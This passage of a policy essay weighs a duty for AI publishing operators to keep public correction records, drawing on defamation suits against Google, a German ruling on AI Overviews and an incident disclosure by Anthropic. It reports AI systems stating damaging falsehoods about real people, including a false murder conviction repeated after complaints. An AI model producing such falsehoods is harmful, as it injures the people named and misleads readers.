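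More recent cases have gone further. In July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over false statements from its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). In September another judge let part of a suit against Google by James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, proceed. Neither of these American cases has established that Google must pay. A German court has held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that the company is contesting the ruling.

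Keene's case shows why correcting an AI system is harder than correcting an article. He alleges that AI Overviews said in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence for killing three women. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he also alleges that it was still publishing false claims about him in late September 2026, long after he complained. A newspaper can correct a sentence once, but a system that writes a new answer for every search can keep producing the same falsehood. Correcting it does little unless the operator also tests whether the claim comes back.

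### The case against a duty

A correction record could give defamation plaintiffs better evidence. Public figures in the US have to prove actual malice, meaning the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's theory for proving this, which apparently relies on the chatbot's own statements about Google. Those statements are poor evidence because chatbots can make up claims about their makers as easily as about anyone else. A log entry showing that the operator learned of the error on Monday and left it up until Friday would be much stronger evidence.

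Lawmakers could reduce this risk by barring people from using a quick correction to prove fault. American courts already have a similar rule for repairs after an accident, so that owners aren't afraid to fix a broken step. The protection should cover only quick corrections, because a court should know about the four-day delay.

Disclosing problems also attracts scrutiny. After Anthropic disclosed its security incidents, the office of US Representative Casar sent a follow-up letter asking what the company's internal rules on reporting incidents were and whether it would guarantee that nothing similar happened again. Those are fair questions, but a company that had found the same problems and kept quiet wouldn't have received them.

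Finding errors can be expensive too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed a case. The company then searched roughly 481 million and found nothing else as serious. A one-person business couldn't do that, and a law that demanded it would leave publishing to large companies. But the briefing's operator doesn't need to, because ordinary software can compare every figure in an issue with the official tables before publication. A sensible rule would require all operators to correct errors they know about, and only those with large audiences to pay for audits.

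The objection about length is harder to answer. An agent that publishes 1,000 claims a week and gets 4% wrong would make 2,080 errors a year. Reading every correction at 30 seconds each would take more than 17 hours, and an operator could hide the correction of a false accusation among hundreds of corrected misspellings. Few subscribers will read such a list, but someone who copied a figure can search the list for that figure, and software can check the other entries.

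Requiring operators to record only errors that change the meaning would shorten the public list, but it would let operators decide which errors those are. An auditor can check those decisions by sampling the edits an operator called minor, but only if the operator keeps every old version, including those that never appear on the public list.
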